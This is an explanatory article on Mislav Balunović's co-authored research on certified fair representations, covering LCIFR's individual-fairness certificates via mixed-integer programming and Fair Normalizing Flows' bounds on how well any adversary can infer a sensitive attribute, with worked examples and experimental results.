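# Mislav Balunović's work on certified individual fairness and fair representations

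## Why prove that a data representation is fair

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one party transforms data about people before anyone uses it to make decisions. The aim is to limit how much those decisions can discriminate, whoever makes them. A bank, for example, would receive a list of numbers in place of each loan applicant's income, postcode and job history. The transformed data, z, is the representation of the original data, x. The function that turns x into z, usually a neural network, is the encoder. Most early evidence for such methods came from experiments in which researchers trained an encoder, tried some classifiers on its output and measured how fair the results were. Mislav Balunović, who took a doctorate in computer science at ETH Zurich under Martin Vechev, co-wrote two papers that replaced part of that evidence with proofs.

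*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović, Fischer and Vechev, NeurIPS 2020) presents a way to prove, for one person at a time, that everyone who counts as similar to that person gets the same decision. The method and its software are both called LCIFR. The later paper *Fair Normalizing Flows*, or FNF (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021, published at ICLR 2022), bounds how well anyone could guess a person's group, such as race or sex, from the representation.

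### One dataset, many users

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the setting with an example they credit to a 2019 talk by Moustapha Cisse and Sanmi Koyejo. Several teams at a company build models from the same customer data. One team might decide who gets a loan offer, another might set credit limits, and others might later use the data in ways nobody has thought of yet. Each team wants accurate predictions and may not care about fairness, but the company has to meet ethical or legal requirements for all of them. It could inspect every model whenever a team trains or retrains it, or it could process the data once before sharing it and give the teams only the result.

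Deleting the columns for race and sex would not be enough, because other columns reveal them. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) cites redlining, in which a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class. A sensitive attribute is a property, such as race, sex or age, on which decisions should not depend. The encoder has to suppress it wherever traces of it appear in the data, while leaving the teams enough information to make good predictions.

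McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, divide the work among three parties. A data regulator defines fairness and oversees it, a data producer transforms the data, and a data user, whom Ruoss and colleagues call the data consumer, trains a classifier on the transformed data and makes the decisions. In their loan example, a government authority is the regulator, a credit bureau the producer, and a bank the user. They recommend this division even within a single organisation, for the checks and balances it provides. Inside a company, the compliance office could be the regulator, a central data team the producer, and the product teams the users.

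The arrangement is meant for data consumers who cannot be relied on to be fair. Indifferent consumers care only about accuracy, while adversarial ones want to discriminate. The data producer does not need to know what either kind is trying to predict. For example, a credit bureau may never learn which of a bank's customers defaulted on a particular type of loan, because the bank keeps that record confidential.

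Fair representations predate this division of labour. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, trained an encoder that describes each person by their probabilities of belonging to various clusters. They aimed for group fairness, individual fairness and accuracy, and reported that the representation could also be used for other classification tasks. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, objected that the method still ties the representation to one prediction target and one protected group, both fixed in advance. The principle behind the method has lasted better than its encoder. As Balunović and colleagues restate it, if a representation is fair by some definition, every classifier that uses it is fair by that definition too.

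This protection can worsen the achievable balance between accuracy and fairness, a loss that McNamara and colleagues call the cost of mistrust. Suppose a trusted party chooses the decision rule that best balances the two, first using the original data x and then using only z. The cost of mistrust is the difference between the two results. It is never negative, because any rule that works on z can also be applied to x by encoding x first. It is zero if the encoder gives the same z only to people whom the trusted party would have treated alike anyway. The restriction to z is aimed at dishonest teams, but it limits honest ones too. A company that trusts all its teams, and may lawfully show them the sensitive attribute, would do better to build fairness into each classifier directly.

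### Two definitions of fairness

The two papers use different definitions of "fair". LCIFR concerns individual fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat similar individuals similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave this a mathematical form. They assume a distance d(x, x′) between any two people, chosen for the task at hand and running from 0 to 1, and they let decisions involve chance. For a yes-or-no decision their condition is:

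|P(yes for x) − P(yes for x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Two customers at distance 0.05 may differ in their chance of a loan by at most five percentage points, while two at distance 1 may differ by any amount. Ruoss and colleagues use a simpler version, in which two people either count as similar or do not, and similar people must get the same decision.

FNF concerns group fairness, which requires chosen statistics of the decisions to be equal across groups. The most familiar is demographic parity: each group has the same rate of positive decisions. Where the rates differ, the demographic parity distance measures the gap. For a classifier h and a sensitive attribute a with two values, it is:

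|P(h = 1 | a = 0) − P(h = 1 | a = 1)|

The "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses the ratio of the same two rates. Equalised odds, another criterion, compares only people with the same true outcome, so it may suit cases where, for example, actual default rates differ between the groups.

Neither definition implies the other. Take 1,000 of the company's customers, 100 of them from a minority, with credit scores distributed in the proportions of an example by Dwork and colleagues:

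| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority customers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Other customers | 810 | 90 | 900 |

Suppose the distance between two customers is 0 if both are high scorers or both are low scorers, and 1 otherwise. If the loan team makes its better offer to every high scorer and nobody else, it treats similar customers identically, so individual fairness holds. But 10% of the minority get the offer, compared with 90% of the others, so the demographic parity distance is 0.8.

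Now suppose the team keeps that rule for the majority and reverses it for the minority, so that the 90 minority customers with low scores get the offer and the 10 with high scores do not. Both groups now receive the offer at a rate of 90%, so the parity distance falls to zero. Yet every minority customer gets the opposite decision from a majority customer with the same kind of score. Dwork and colleagues describe how a firm may deliberately pick unqualified members of a group to build a case for discriminating against that group later.

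A rule can satisfy both definitions only if it ignores credit scores. Under individual fairness, the team must give all low scorers the same chance of an offer, p, and all high scorers the same chance, q. The minority's offer rate is then 0.9p + 0.1q and the majority's is 0.1p + 0.9q, so the gap between them is 0.8 times the difference between p and q. Parity requires equal rates, so p must equal q.

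Dwork and colleagues prove in general that the largest parity distance an individually fair rule can produce equals the earthmover distance between the two groups. This is the least average distance the members of one group would have to move to make it look like the other. In the example, 80% of the minority would have to move from low to high, a distance of 1, which again gives 0.8. Individual fairness therefore ensures parity when the groups are alike in everything the regulator considers relevant, but when they are far apart, the regulator has to choose between individual fairness and parity.

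Individual fairness alone can be abused. In the example above, a hostile company could replace its weaker offer with an insulting one, driving away 90 of its 100 minority customers but only 90 of the other 900. It could do this without treating similar people differently.

Real search results can satisfy parity between groups and still be unfair to individuals. Lahoti and colleagues examined the results of an employer's search for a "Brand Strategist" on the German job portal Xing in January 2017. The top ten met a statistical criterion of gender parity, but a man with a work-experience figure of 139 and an education figure of 25 ranked fifth, while a woman with figures of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth. Lahoti and colleagues call their qualifications very similar, though someone else might disagree, since two numbers describe a candidate only roughly.

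That disagreement is the main practical difficulty with individual fairness, because somebody has to say who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues considered access to a justified distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and imagined that a regulator would impose one or a civil rights organisation would propose one. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025), which studies fairness in networks of users and items, still describes similarity information for every pair as an often unrealistic requirement.

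### What a certificate adds to a test

Both papers address the concern that the owner of a dataset does not control what others later do with it. Balunović and colleagues add a legal reason, citing the European Union's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and a post from the same year on the US Federal Trade Commission's business blog. They interpret these as signs that regulators were preparing to hold organisations accountable for the data they produce unless they could guarantee non-discrimination. This is a strong interpretation of a draft law and a blog post, but a company that must answer for teams it does not closely supervise clearly has a use for evidence of fairness that holds whatever those teams do.

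Testing gives weaker evidence than a proof. To test individual fairness for one customer, the company could generate a few thousand variants of the customer's record, changing the sex and slightly adjusting the income, and check that the decision stays the same. If income can vary continuously, there are infinitely many variants, and the test doesn't show whether the decision would change for those it left out.

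To test whether z hides the sensitive attribute, the company could train an adversary, a classifier that tries to guess the attribute from z. If this adversary fails, another may still succeed. Stronger adversaries have since guessed the attribute from representations that earlier researchers had trained to hide it. McNamara and colleagues also point out that a party that cares only about accuracy may prefer to test with a weak learner, because that makes the representation look fair.

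A certificate is a proof, or a bound with stated confidence, that the fairness property holds. McNamara and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for demographic parity, and the reasoning is short. Any yes-or-no decision doubles as a guess about the person's group: guess a = 1 on a yes and a = 0 on a no. The balanced accuracy of that guess, the average of its accuracy on each group, is:

½ [P(yes | a = 1) + P(no | a = 0)] = ½ [1 + P(yes | a = 1) − P(yes | a = 0)]

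If a team's decisions favour group 1 by ten percentage points, those decisions also serve as guesses of group membership with a balanced accuracy of 55%. So if no guesser working from the representation z can exceed 55%, no decision based on z can have a parity distance above 0.10. The same holds for decisions that favour group 0, because swapping the guesses gives the same accuracy. The bound therefore covers every classifier that uses z, including those not yet built.

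It is hard to prove that a bound holds for every possible guesser. To know how well the best one would do, the producer needs the true probability of each group given z, but in practice it has to estimate this from a finite sample. McNamara and colleagues warn that the bound may be sensitive to errors in the estimate. FNF uses a type of encoder that lets the producer compute the best guesser once it has a model of how the original data is distributed in each group.

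The earlier guarantees of individual fairness from McNamara and colleagues hold only with a certain probability for a new person from the same population. Ruoss and colleagues designed LCIFR to certify fairness for a particular customer, regardless of anyone else in the data. The certificate does not show that the decision is good, since a company that treats everybody equally badly also satisfies individual fairness.

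The technique behind this certificate comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier change its answer. To defend against them, researchers sought to prove local robustness, which means that no alteration up to a given size changes the answer. A classifier h is locally robust at a point z, within a distance r, if h(z′) = h(z) for every z′ whose coordinates each differ from those of z by at most r.

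Suppose z has two coordinates and the classifier answers yes whenever z₁ + z₂ is greater than 1. At the point (0.8, 0.6) the sum is 1.4, so the answer is yes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most r, the worst case is that both fall by r. The sum is then 1.4 − 2r, which stays above 1 as long as r is less than 0.2. For any such r, this calculation proves that the answer is yes at all of the infinitely many points the attacker can reach. The calculation is harder for neural networks, but researchers have developed optimisation and approximation methods that reach the same kind of conclusion for them.

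Ruoss and colleagues use this proof to establish fairness. Suppose the central data team shows that everyone similar to a given customer has a representation within distance r of that customer's. If a product team then proves that its classifier is robust within r, it has also proved that the classifier treats the customer fairly. The product team does not need to know which people the regulator counts as similar, or why.

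## LCIFR: certifying that similar people get the same decision

To apply this kind of proof to neural networks, LCIFR needs a precise rule for who is similar and an encoder that keeps similar people's representations close together.

### Writing down who is similar

The regulator's rule is the similarity constraint φ(x, x′), which is true if x′ counts as similar to x and false otherwise. In the main example that Ruoss and colleagues give, two people are similar if they meet both of these conditions:

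- xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every categorical attribute i except race
- |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ α for every numerical attribute j, such as income

Regulators can build other rules by joining comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", as long as each comparison involves only linear functions of the attributes. A condition such as x² < 3 is not allowed, because the later proof could not represent it exactly. People can read and dispute such rules more easily than a distance that an algorithm has learned from data. Such rules suit tables better than photographs, where no single pixel stands for age or race. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) later adapted the approach to images.

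The experiments use five kinds of constraint:

- Noise lets numerical attributes differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For age in the Adult census data, that is about four years.
- Cat lets people differ only in chosen categorical attributes, such as gender or race.
- Cat + Noise allows both kinds of difference at once.
- Attribute makes the tolerance depend on the person. In Adult, two people below the median age of 37 are similar if their ages are within 2.63 years, and two people above it if they are within 5.26 years.
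- Quantiles ranks law school applicants by grades within their own racial group, white or non-white, and compares the ranks. Two applicants can be similar even if their grades are far apart.

### Training the encoder and the classifier

The producer wants an encoder f with the following property:

if φ(x, x′), then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ

The expression ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ is the largest difference between the two representations in any coordinate, and δ is a target that the producer and consumer agree on beforehand. Neural networks learn by reducing a numerical loss, so the producer has to turn this logical statement into a number. LCIFR does so with DL2, a system from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. The DL2 loss is zero exactly when a statement is true and positive when it is false. Its main rules are:

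| Statement | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if both are zero, while a product is zero if either is. "If φ, then close" means the same as "not φ, or close", so its loss is a product:

L(not φ) × max(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ − δ, 0)

The loss is positive whenever two similar people's representations are more than δ apart. If the two people are dissimilar, the first factor is zero, so the loss does not constrain where the encoder maps them.

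For most people, infinitely many similar people are possible, so the producer searches for a counterexample x′, a person similar to x whose representation is too far from that of x. The search uses projected gradient descent, changing the attributes of x′ in small steps that push the two representations apart. After each step, it moves any attribute that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range. After 25 steps, the producer adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss at the point the search has reached, then restarts the search with the adjusted encoder.

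This procedure does not suit categories such as race, because there is no small step from one race to another. Software usually stores race as a row of zeros with a single 1. If the search could change each entry by up to 0.3, it could reach (0.7, 0.3, 0), which still mostly describes the first race. With a limit of 0.9, it could reach (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which does not describe any real person. Ruoss and colleagues instead let every entry range from 0 to 1 and rescale the row so that it adds up to 1. The search can then reach any race, though it may also stop at a mixture such as (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). These mixtures affect only the training, because the later proof allows only whole categories.

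An encoder that gave everyone the same representation would have zero fairness loss, but the representation would be useless for prediction. The producer therefore also trains a provisional classifier to predict a known outcome from z, and minimises the prediction loss plus γ times the fairness loss. A larger γ puts more weight on fairness.

The consumer trains its own classifier on the representations. To make it robust, the consumer shifts each z by up to δ in the most damaging direction and trains the classifier to predict the right outcome anyway. This raised the share of people certified by about 7% at most for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For a neural network with two hidden layers, it raised that share from 34% to 70.8% on the Health data and lowered accuracy by 1.6%.

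One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ruoss and colleagues saw this as a disadvantage compared with group-fair representations, which protect people no matter how the consumer trains its classifier. An LCIFR representation lets the company find out whether a consumer's classifier passes the check, but it does not by itself make a careless consumer fair.

### Proving fairness for one person

A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one. For the proof, the producer computes the latent radius:

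ε = the maximum of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ over all x′ similar to x

This step does not use the target δ, and ε can be larger or smaller than δ. Overestimating ε is safe, though some people may lose their certificates, but underestimating it would invalidate the proof. Another gradient search is therefore not enough, because it could underestimate ε.

LCIFR uses mixed-integer linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A solver that runs to completion finds the true maximum. To describe every person x′ similar to x, the producer creates a variable between xⱼ − α and xⱼ + α for each numerical attribute. Each categorical attribute becomes a set of variables that equal 0 or 1 and add up to 1, so that x′ has, for example, exactly one race.

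The encoder has to go into the same problem. Most of its operations are weighted sums, which are already linear. The exceptions are its ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A unit with input t has output v = max(t, 0). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode this exactly. They first find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on t, and then distinguish three cases:

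- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is always t.
- If l < 0 < u, they add a switch b, equal to 0 or 1, and require v ≥ 0, v ≥ t, v ≤ u·b and v ≤ t − l(1 − b).

When b = 1, the last condition becomes v ≤ t, and since v ≥ t as well, v must equal t. When b = 0, the third condition becomes v ≤ 0, so v must be 0.

Each switch doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. Many problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. The producer solves one problem for each coordinate of z and takes the largest result as ε.

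The consumer receives z and ε. Its classifier h gives each label a score and chooses the label with the highest. Let M be the whole model, encoder and classifier together, and let y = M(x) be the decision for this person. For every other label y′, the consumer computes:

the maximum of h_y′(z′) − h_y(z′) over all z′ within ε of z in every coordinate

Theorem 1 of Ruoss and colleagues states that if this maximum is below zero for every y′ other than y, then M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ similar to x. By the definition of ε, the representation f(x′) of any such x′ is within ε of z in every coordinate. The consumer has shown that the classifier chooses y at every point in that range, so M(x′) = y = M(x).

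In the printed theorem, y is the "true label", but in the proof it is the model's own decision. A certificate can therefore cover a wrong decision if all similar people would get the same decision.

The consumer doesn't need φ or x, because they matter only for establishing z and ε. But it needs a new z and ε for each applicant, so the producer has to stay involved after releasing the encoder.

Suppose, for example, that the encoder computes a single number, z = 0.5s + 0.1g, from a score s and an attribute g that is 0 or 1. A person with s = 1 and g = 0 has z = 0.5. The regulator counts people as similar if their scores differ by at most 0.3, whatever their g. Among people similar to this person, z ranges from 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 = 0.75. The farther endpoint is 0.25 away from 0.5, so ε = 0.25 and the consumer has to check every z from 0.25 to 0.75.

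If the classifier outputs yes whenever z is above 0.2, it outputs yes throughout this interval, and the person gets a certificate. If the threshold is 0.3, the classifier outputs no between 0.25 and 0.3, so the proof fails, even though no similar person has a representation below 0.35 and all of them would get a yes. The interval extends equally far on both sides of z, and its lower end contains no similar people. The proof also fails with a threshold of 0.4, but in that case the decisions do differ, because the person gets a yes and someone similar at 0.35 gets a no. The consumer cannot distinguish these two failures using only z and ε.

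Training helps by reducing ε. If the encoder learned to ignore g, similar people would lie between 0.35 and 0.65, ε would fall to 0.15, and the threshold of 0.3 would pass. Dividing every representation by ten would not help, because the equivalent threshold would shrink by the same factor.

### How many people get a certificate

Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on six datasets. The tasks were to predict:

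- income above $50,000 (Adult)
- reoffending within two years (Compas)
- whether a community has more violent crime than the median (Crime)
- credit risk (German)
- a measure of patients' ten-year mortality (Health)
- success in the bar exam (Law School)

The encoders were small, with at most one hidden layer of 20 units and a representation of 20 numbers. The classifier was logistic regression. The baseline used the same set-up with γ = 0, which removes the fairness loss. The table gives selected results as percentages, with the baseline first and LCIFR second. "Certified" is the share of people in the test set for whom the proof succeeded.

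| Constraint | Dataset | Certified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adult | 59.0 → 97.8 | 83.0 → 81.4 | 74.5 → 70.9 |
| Cat | Adult | 79.9 → 100 | 83.3 → 83.1 | 74.7 → 73.9 |
| Cat + Noise | Health | 24.7 → 97.3 | 80.7 → 80.7 | 77.2 → 76.5 |
| Cat + Noise | Crime | 6.2 → 63.3 | 84.4 → 81.5 | 84.4 → 81.7 |
| Cat + Noise | German | 68.0 → 95.5 | 76.0 → 70.0 | 69.2 → 49.8 |
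| Cat + Noise | Law School | 11.6 → 28.9 | 84.4 → 84.5 | 76.1 → 75.5 |

The Health result is the most impressive because the certified share rises by 72.6 percentage points while balanced accuracy hardly changes. Law School has the lowest certified share, which Ruoss and colleagues attribute to the small γ of 0.1 they chose for it.

On the German credit data, LCIFR had a certification rate of 95.5%, but its predictions were no more accurate than a constant answer. Its balanced accuracy, reported in an appendix, was 49.8%, while a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%. Its ordinary accuracy was 70.0%, below the 71.0% it would have achieved by calling everyone in the test set a good risk. A constant answer is perfectly fair by this definition, so the high certification rate is little evidence of whether fairness and useful prediction can go together on these data. Ruoss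 and colleagues acknowledge this case as an exception to the otherwise small losses in balanced accuracy.

The same thing happened when they varied γ on the Crime data. At γ = 2 the classifier was 84.6% accurate, and 52.3% of the test set had certificates. At γ = 20 the whole test set did, but accuracy fell to 50.8% because the classifier always gave the same answer. They advise producers to raise γ until accuracy falls below the level the producers require. Where most people have the same outcome, as in the German data, producers would do better to watch balanced accuracy.

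The transfer experiment tested whether one representation could serve several teams. The producer trained the encoder on the Health data without the labels for five groups of medical conditions, and added a loss to make the representation keep enough information to reconstruct the original record. The consumer then trained a classifier for each group. Between 86.1% and 98.4% of patients got certificates on these new tasks, with accuracies from 72.4% to 75.4%.

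Here too, the certification rate rose as the predictions became less informative. Balanced accuracy fell from 70.8% on the task with the lowest certification rate, 86.1%, to 56.0% on the task with the highest, and the other three tasks followed the same order. The representation did transfer, but the certification rates were probably high partly because classifiers gave most patients the same answer.

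Certification took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the dataset. With 200 hidden units and a representation of 200 numbers, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds per person on Adult and certified 92.6% under the Noise constraint. A faster method lets the switches take fractional values. The proof remains valid because this can only overestimate the range of outputs. This method certified 91.4% and took 1.13 seconds per person. Checking all 15,060 people in the test set one after another would take less than five hours with the faster method and five and a half days with the exact solver.

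All these comparisons are with LCIFR's own baseline. The NeurIPS committee that accepted the paper encouraged Ruoss and colleagues to add others. They explained that existing methods for individually fair representations either defined similarity differently or used components that they could not certify efficiently. The experiments therefore show that the fairness loss works, but not that LCIFR beats those methods.

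People without a certificate may still have been treated fairly, as the example with the threshold of 0.3 showed. Zhang and Sun (2025) seem to have overlooked this in *Correct-By-Construction*. They report an "empirical individual fairness" of 51.10% for LCIFR on Law School and conclude that it treats 2,191 people unfairly. But LCIFR also certified 51.1% of people in the original Cat experiment, and their figure for ordinary training, 25.60%, matches the original baseline's certification rate. If they reused these numbers, nobody has proved whether the 2,191 people were treated fairly or unfairly.

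### What the similarity rule leaves out

Ruoss and colleagues state two limits besides the possibility that a model treats everyone equally badly. Even a careful regulator may write an unconscious bias into φ, and a dishonest producer can defeat the scheme. In the small example, a producer could report ε = 0.1 when the true value is 0.25. A consumer with a threshold of 0.38 would then "prove" fairness, although someone similar at 0.35 would be rejected. The consumer has neither φ nor x, so it cannot detect the false report. Someone with access to both, and to the encoder, would have to recompute ε.

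A rule that only requires the model to ignore race may also let it reject everyone from a mostly black neighbourhood. The rule compares a black applicant with an otherwise identical white applicant, who has the same postcode, so everyone rejected can still have a certificate. Deleting the columns that a Cat constraint allows to vary would certify everyone, since similar people would then have identical data. LCIFR's 100% on Adult under Cat is thus no better than deletion would achieve, and its 51.1% on Law School is worse. The Noise constraints are a harder test, because deleting race or gender does not remove small differences in income or age.

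Regulators can write a stronger φ. They could let postcode vary along with race, or use a rule like Quantiles. Under Quantiles, LCIFR raised the certified share on Law School from 56.5% to 76.9%, while accuracy stayed at 84.2%. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use distances that account for how strongly each feature correlates with the sensitive ones.

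### One person or the whole model

LCIFR's guarantee is local, meaning that it covers one person and everyone similar to that person. *FairQuant* (2024) defines the global alternative, in which the model must treat every possible input fairly. Benussi and colleagues object that LCIFR checks only a finite set of people, so the model could still treat others unfairly. They use mixed-integer programming to bound how much the model's output can differ between any two similar people, including people who are not in any dataset.

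This broader guarantee takes a lot of computation. Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, note that training a network of only 32 hidden units for global fairness can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. The guarantee also covers absurd cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. As a compromise, they propose bounding average unfairness across populations close to the observed one.

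If a similarity rule allows a numerical tolerance in some attribute, it is also logically impossible to certify every possible applicant unless the decision ignores that attribute. Suppose applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by at most $1,000 and everything else is equal. Someone earning $30,000 is similar to someone earning $31,000, who is similar to someone earning $32,000, and so on. If every possible applicant had an LCIFR certificate, everyone along this chain would get the same decision, so income could not affect it. Any model that uses an income cut-off must therefore leave people near the cut-off without certificates. Benussi and colleagues avoid this by limiting how much the model's output can change between similar people, instead of requiring identical decisions.

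Local certificates give a company no advance assurance about its next customer. But the producer can compute ε when that customer applies, and the consumer can run its check before announcing a decision. This takes about a second with encoders as small as those in the main experiments. The company could then send anyone without a certificate to a human reviewer.

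## Fair Normalizing Flows: bounding what any adversary can recover

LCIFR protects people only if the consumer's classifier passes a check. Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF) needs no cooperation from the consumer, because it limits how far any classifier trained on the representation can favour one group. Balunović and colleagues developed it in response to a weakness in adversarial training, which was perhaps the most prominent way to learn fair representations at the time.

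### Why adversarial training leaks

In adversarial training, the producer trains the encoder alongside an adversary and adjusts the encoder until that adversary does badly. Balunović and colleagues tested three such methods on the Adult census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They attacked each representation first with the kind of adversary used in training, then with a new kind. The table gives each adversary's accuracy in percent; random guessing scores 50.

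| Method | Income prediction | Adversary of the kind used in training | New adversary | Upper bound for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90 | 50.00 | 85.18 | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09 | 72.05 | 84.58 | none |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99 | 66.68 | 74.50 | none |
| FNF | 84.43 | not applicable | 59.56 | 61.12 |

MaxEnt-ARL hides sex perfectly from its own adversary, but a new adversary guesses it with 85.18% accuracy. The new attacks were simple. LAFTR had trained against a network with one layer of 8 units, and a network with three layers of 200 units defeated it. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the representation was enough.

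The problem persists. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used adversarial training to try to remove patients' sex from representations of chest X-rays. Newly trained classifiers still recovered it with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for encoders that weren't trained to hide sex. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen man above a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

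To give a guarantee, the producer needs an upper bound on what any adversary can recover, but each adversary the producer trains gives only a lower bound.

### The best possible adversary

Suppose the producer knows the density of representations in each group, p₀(z) and p₁(z), which describes how concentrated the group's members are around each z. The best adversary then has a simple rule: guess the group with the higher density at z. Its success depends on the statistical distance between the groups:

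Δ = ½ ∫ |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| dz

Δ is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. Some of the proofs by Balunović and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2 from total variation, but their accuracy formula is correct only with it. Without it, Δ would be 2 for groups that don't overlap, and the formula would give an impossible adversary accuracy of 150%.

The adversary guesses group 1 wherever p₁ is higher. The share of group 1 in that region exceeds the share of group 0 by Δ. No other region gives a larger difference, because enlarging this one adds places where group 0 is denser, and shrinking it removes places where group 1 is denser. The adversary's balanced accuracy is half of one plus this difference, or (1 + Δ)/2.

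Since any decision based on z can also serve as a guess about the group, Δ is also the largest demographic parity distance a classifier using z can have. For the FNF model in the table, the bound of 61.12% corresponds to a Δ of 0.22, so a hostile consumer could still favour one sex by up to 22 percentage points.

### An invertible encoder for each group

With an ordinary neural network as encoder, the producer can't compute these densities. Many different people x may end up at the same z, and the producer would have to find them all and add up their contributions. FNF uses normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, so that within a group each z comes from exactly one x. It has two of them, f₀ for group 0 and f₁ for group 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of group a's representations:

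density at z = pₐ(x) × |det ∂x/∂z|, where x = fₐ⁻¹(z)

Here pₐ(x) is the density of the original data in group a, and the determinant measures how much the inverse encoder stretches or squeezes the space around z. If x is a single number and the encoder doubles it, the same people are spread over twice the range, so the density halves.

Flows are structured so that the determinant is easy to compute. Each layer of RealNVP, the flow that Balunović and colleagues mostly used as an encoder, leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute how far to stretch and shift the others. The determinant is then the product of the stretching factors. A second architecture, Neural Spline Flows, gave almost the same results.

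"Fair Normalizing Flows" uses an artificial example to illustrate the benefit of treating the groups separately. Group 0 forms two clusters, around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The outcome is positive if both coordinates have the same sign. The second coordinate reveals the group. But if f₀ leaves its group unchanged and f₁ reverses both signs, group 1's clusters coincide with group 0's. The representation z then no longer reveals the group, and the outcome is positive almost exactly when the first coordinate of z is positive. In 100 runs with different random seeds, adversarial training rarely found a fair representation of these data, while FNF found one reliably.

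To train the encoders, the producer would ideally reduce Δ itself. Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because the best adversary's answer jumps between 0 and 1. FNF reduces the symmetrised KL divergence instead. KL(p, q) is the average of log p(z) − log q(z) over representations drawn from p, and the symmetrised version adds KL(q, p). It controls Δ through the inequality:

Δ² ≤ ¼ [KL(p₀, p₁) + KL(p₁, p₀)]

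If the sum in brackets is 0.04, for example, Δ is at most 0.1. At each training step, the producer draws a batch of people from each group, encodes them and computes both groups' densities at every z. It then adjusts the encoders and a provisional classifier to reduce γ times the divergence plus (1 − γ) times the prediction loss, where γ runs from 0, for accuracy alone, to 1, for fairness alone. After training, the producer estimates Δ with the best adversary, so the certificate does not rely on the looser inequality used in training.

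Training changes which records from the two groups share a representation. Every z decodes to one record through f₀ and another through f₁. In a cluster of communities from the Crime data, Balunović and colleagues compared the real community behind each z with its counterpart in the other group. With γ = 0, the average log-density was −4.3 for the real communities and −130.1 for the counterparts. The counterparts were practically impossible, so the best adversary could easily tell which community was real. With γ = 1, the averages were −2.8 and −3.0.

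### Matching categories by rank

If the data consist of categories, the producer can find the best invertible encoders without training. Suppose the only feature is a customer's savings, with these shares in each group:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

On the original data, Δ is ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the best adversary is right 70% of the time. Balunović and colleagues prove that Δ is smallest when the producer sorts each group's categories by probability and pairs them by rank. If any two pairs are out of order, swapping them never increases the distance. The most common category in group 0 therefore gets the same code as the most common in group 1:

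| Code | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High (0.5) | Low (0.6) |
| 2 | Medium (0.3) | Medium (0.3) |
| 3 | Low (0.2) | High (0.1) |

Now Δ is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, and no adversary that sees only the code can exceed 55% accuracy. An invertible encoder can't lower Δ further here, because it can rename the categories but not split or merge them.

Using the codes can make the bank's predictions less accurate. Suppose the groups are equally large, and everyone with high or medium savings repays while nobody with low savings does. The bank could predict repayment perfectly from the original data, but code 1 mixes group 0's best customers with group 1's worst. The bank's most accurate rule using the codes is to lend only to people with code 2. This rule is wrong for 50% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, so accuracy falls to 70%.

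The producer can limit this damage by first dividing the categories by predicted outcome and then matching ranks within each part. In the example, this restores perfect accuracy, but Δ returns to 0.4. FNF chooses at random between the two encodings, with probabilities set by γ.

### How far the guarantee reaches

If the true densities are known, as in the savings example, the bound is exact. With continuous data or very many categories, the producer usually has to estimate Δ by sampling. It draws records from each group's density, encodes them and counts how often the best adversary guesses group 1. With about 3,500 samples per group, the true Δ is at most 0.05 above the estimate with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.01 takes about 87,000 samples per group. The sample size is rarely an obstacle, since the producer can draw as many samples as it likes from a density model.

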